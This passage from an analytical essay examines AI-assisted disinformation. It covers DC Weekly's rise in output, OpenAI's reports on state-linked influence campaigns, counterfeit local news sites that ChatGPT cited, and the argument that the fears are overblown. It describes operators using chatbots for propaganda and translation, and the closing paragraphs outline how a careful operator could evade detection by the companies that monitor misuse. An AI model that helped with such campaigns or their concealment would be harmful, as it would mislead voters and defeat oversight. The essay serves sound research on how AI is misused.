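Wack and colleagues found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting AI. They compared its output with a busier earlier period because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. In their survey experiment, the rewritten articles were still about as persuasive as the copied ones.

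The articles' subjects also changed. A program estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each article was to mention guns. The average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the equivalent score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after Wack and colleagues allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Their evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is weaker. They had a program divide each article among 28 topics and computed its entropy,

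H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how mixed each article is, not how varied the site is. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would cover everything and still have an average of zero. The longer list of sources that the operators drew on is better evidence of a broader site.

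No comparable site without AI was available as a control, so some of the extra output may have come from new staff or money. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other changes inside the operation could have coincided with the switch. The operation continued after it was exposed, and within months similar sites appeared under the names of other American cities.

### What AI companies have caught

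Four years before DC Weekly adopted AI, OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some users discussed how to misuse the model, but the discussion had declined by May 2019, and the participants showed little technical understanding. The researchers found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse.

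Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that forums reveal what amateurs are planning but not what state-backed groups are doing, because those groups do not discuss their work in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Solaiman and colleagues also expected somebody to eventually build an easy public interface for generating text at scale, which would help unskilled users. DC Weekly fits both warnings, since it was a state-linked operation using a commercial model.

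Such interfaces also made misuse easier to observe, because an operator who uses ChatGPT leaves a record with OpenAI. In May 2024 the company described several covert operations that had used its models. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the operations produced more text with fewer errors, but none reached a large audience. Some of the few genuine replies came from people calling the posts fake. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it".

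The reports from 2026 describe AI as one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators combine it with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use models from more than one company. One user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also had it edit status reports on a much wider effort. OpenAI called that effort "resource-intensive", which suggests that AI had not replaced the staff.

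In June the company banned two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China, as it reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The full *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States. Besides writing posts, the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help with their work reports.

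OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) is the most detailed recent account. The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote social media posts advertising the institute's website, but OpenAI's models did not write the articles on it. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name, including a migration study that was credited to an Australian professor of food science.

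OpenAI found that the campaign's typical posts received few views and that the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had more followers, generally 10,000 to 20,000 each, although follower counts do not show how many people read the posts. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. Category Three operations are active on several platforms and show some signs of reaching real audiences.

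### How machine text feeds disinformation

The most obvious advantage of a language model is that it makes text cheaper to produce. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 American election. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. Nobody outside DC Weekly's operation knows its staff size or budget, so the saving is an inference from its output.

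Translation is better documented. DC Weekly translated Russian state media stories into English. The operators behind the Burke Institute wrote their prompts in Russian, received posts in English and German, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Their poorly translated website called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

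Before the 2024 American election, NewsGuard traced 167 websites posing as local news outlets to a network involving John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. A convincing local paper needs a steady supply of routine stories, and a language model can produce those without a reporter in the town.

More recently, sites have been able to reach readers through search engines and chatbots instead of attracting them directly. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) investigated sites of unknown ownership for the American broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the network had 37 sites, and its operator registered all but one of them within eight minutes. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate for Congress. The sites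 explicitly permitted AI programs to read them and included plain-text lists of their articles for that purpose.

In October 2026, NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Google's Gemini cited it in none. The questions were about races the network covered, and NPR asked each one only once, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT cites the network on political questions in general. The security firm VisionHeight suspects that AI wrote the articles because they appeared in large batches, but it has not established this. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to real voting records, so they deceived readers mainly by posing as local newspapers.

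Other tests of chatbots are more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (July 2026) put 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots. The chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often than the ordinary results.

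*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers to about 180 questions on three international conflicts. But it counted citations to outlets such as Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and a chatbot can cite a source in order to correct it. The NPR test is more informative because it examined what the answers claimed.

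NPR's two results are compatible if chatbots do badly mainly where good sources are scarce. NewsGuard had published fact-checks of the foreign stories, but hardly anyone except the Kalamazoo Beacon had written about one congressional candidate's plans for the cost of living. A working paper by Morgan Wack similarly finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few.

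| Route | What researchers have observed | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | More output from DC Weekly, at unknown cost | Large campaigns run by a handful of people |
| More volume | 2.4 times as many articles a day at DC Weekly | Volume alone changing public opinion |
| Translation | Russian operators posting in English and German | Equal success in languages with little training data |
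| Imitation of local news | Hundreds of counterfeit local sites | Readers losing trust in real local papers |
| Uptake by chatbots | ChatGPT citing the network in 19 of 37 answers | Such answers changing how people vote |

### Whether the fear is overblown

In 2023 the researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. Language models make false stories easier to produce, but such stories were already plentiful. They argued that misinformation is limited by demand, meaning how many people want it, and distribution, meaning whether it reaches them. If readers spend a fixed amount of time on false stories, a site that publishes 2.4 times as many will have fewer readers for each.

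The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without a language model, while the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI has described mostly struggled to find an audience. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reports that the AI-made news sites of a long-running Kremlin campaign had the same difficulty. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), engagement seems to have depended more on the popularity of the accounts that posted the material than on the use of AI to generate it.

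One reply is that AI-written articles can help a campaign even if almost nobody reads them. DC Weekly's operators wanted an audience for the yacht story, and the rewritten news around it made the site look real. The yacht story did spread widely, but this may be mostly due to the people who invented and shared it, and it is unclear how much the surrounding articles helped.

Chatbots pose a harder problem for the argument, because they weaken the limit on distribution. The Kalamazoo Beacon did not need to build a readership, because ChatGPT repeated its claims to people who asked a relevant question. After NPR raised the matter with OpenAI, NPR asked ChatGPT the same question five times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time. But sixteen articles were enough for this, and one person could write that many in a week or two. The lack of competing sources mattered more, so even this case is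 partly about distribution rather than the ease of producing text.

Demand and distribution also differ between countries. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) compares Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and finds that political elites' use of AI for propaganda varied. It criticizes scholarship that assumes AI will transform propaganda everywhere. A ruling party with friendly broadcasters can already reach an audience, so it may not face the limits that hold back a foreign website.

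The evidence so far supports Simon, Altay and Mercier on social media campaigns, where it is still hard to get attention. There is more reason for concern about obscure local questions, where a few articles can supply most of what a chatbot finds.

### What the counts miss

Detector error has little effect on the estimate for American newspapers. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 97%, the corrected share of articles with AI use would be about 9.3%. If Pangram missed 18% of such articles, the highest miss rate in Epoch AI's tests on disguised text, the share would be about 11%. The choice of newspapers may matter more, because the audit covered only papers with working news feeds and leaned toward local and regional ones.

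Counts of content farms and propaganda sites have no such correction, because nobody has a random sample of all websites that pose as news outlets. NewsGuard and Manach can list only the sites they find. NewsGuard and Pangram sell services that help companies avoid AI-written sites, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, though that doesn't necessarily give them a reason to miscount.

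Researchers know only about the covert campaigns that someone has caught, often because the operators made a mistake. Wack and colleagues could date DC Weekly's adoption of AI partly because its operators accidentally published the model's notes. OpenAI can see what its own users do, but not what people generate with an open model on their own computers.

This selection could bias estimates of reach in either direction. Successful stories attract investigators, as the yacht story did, so large campaigns may be overrepresented among the known ones. But careless operators are easier to catch and may also be worse at finding an audience. Measured reach can also be low because a company banned a campaign's accounts before it could spread further. A careful operator who ran an open model, deleted its stray notes and kept each site small could be missing from all of these reports.
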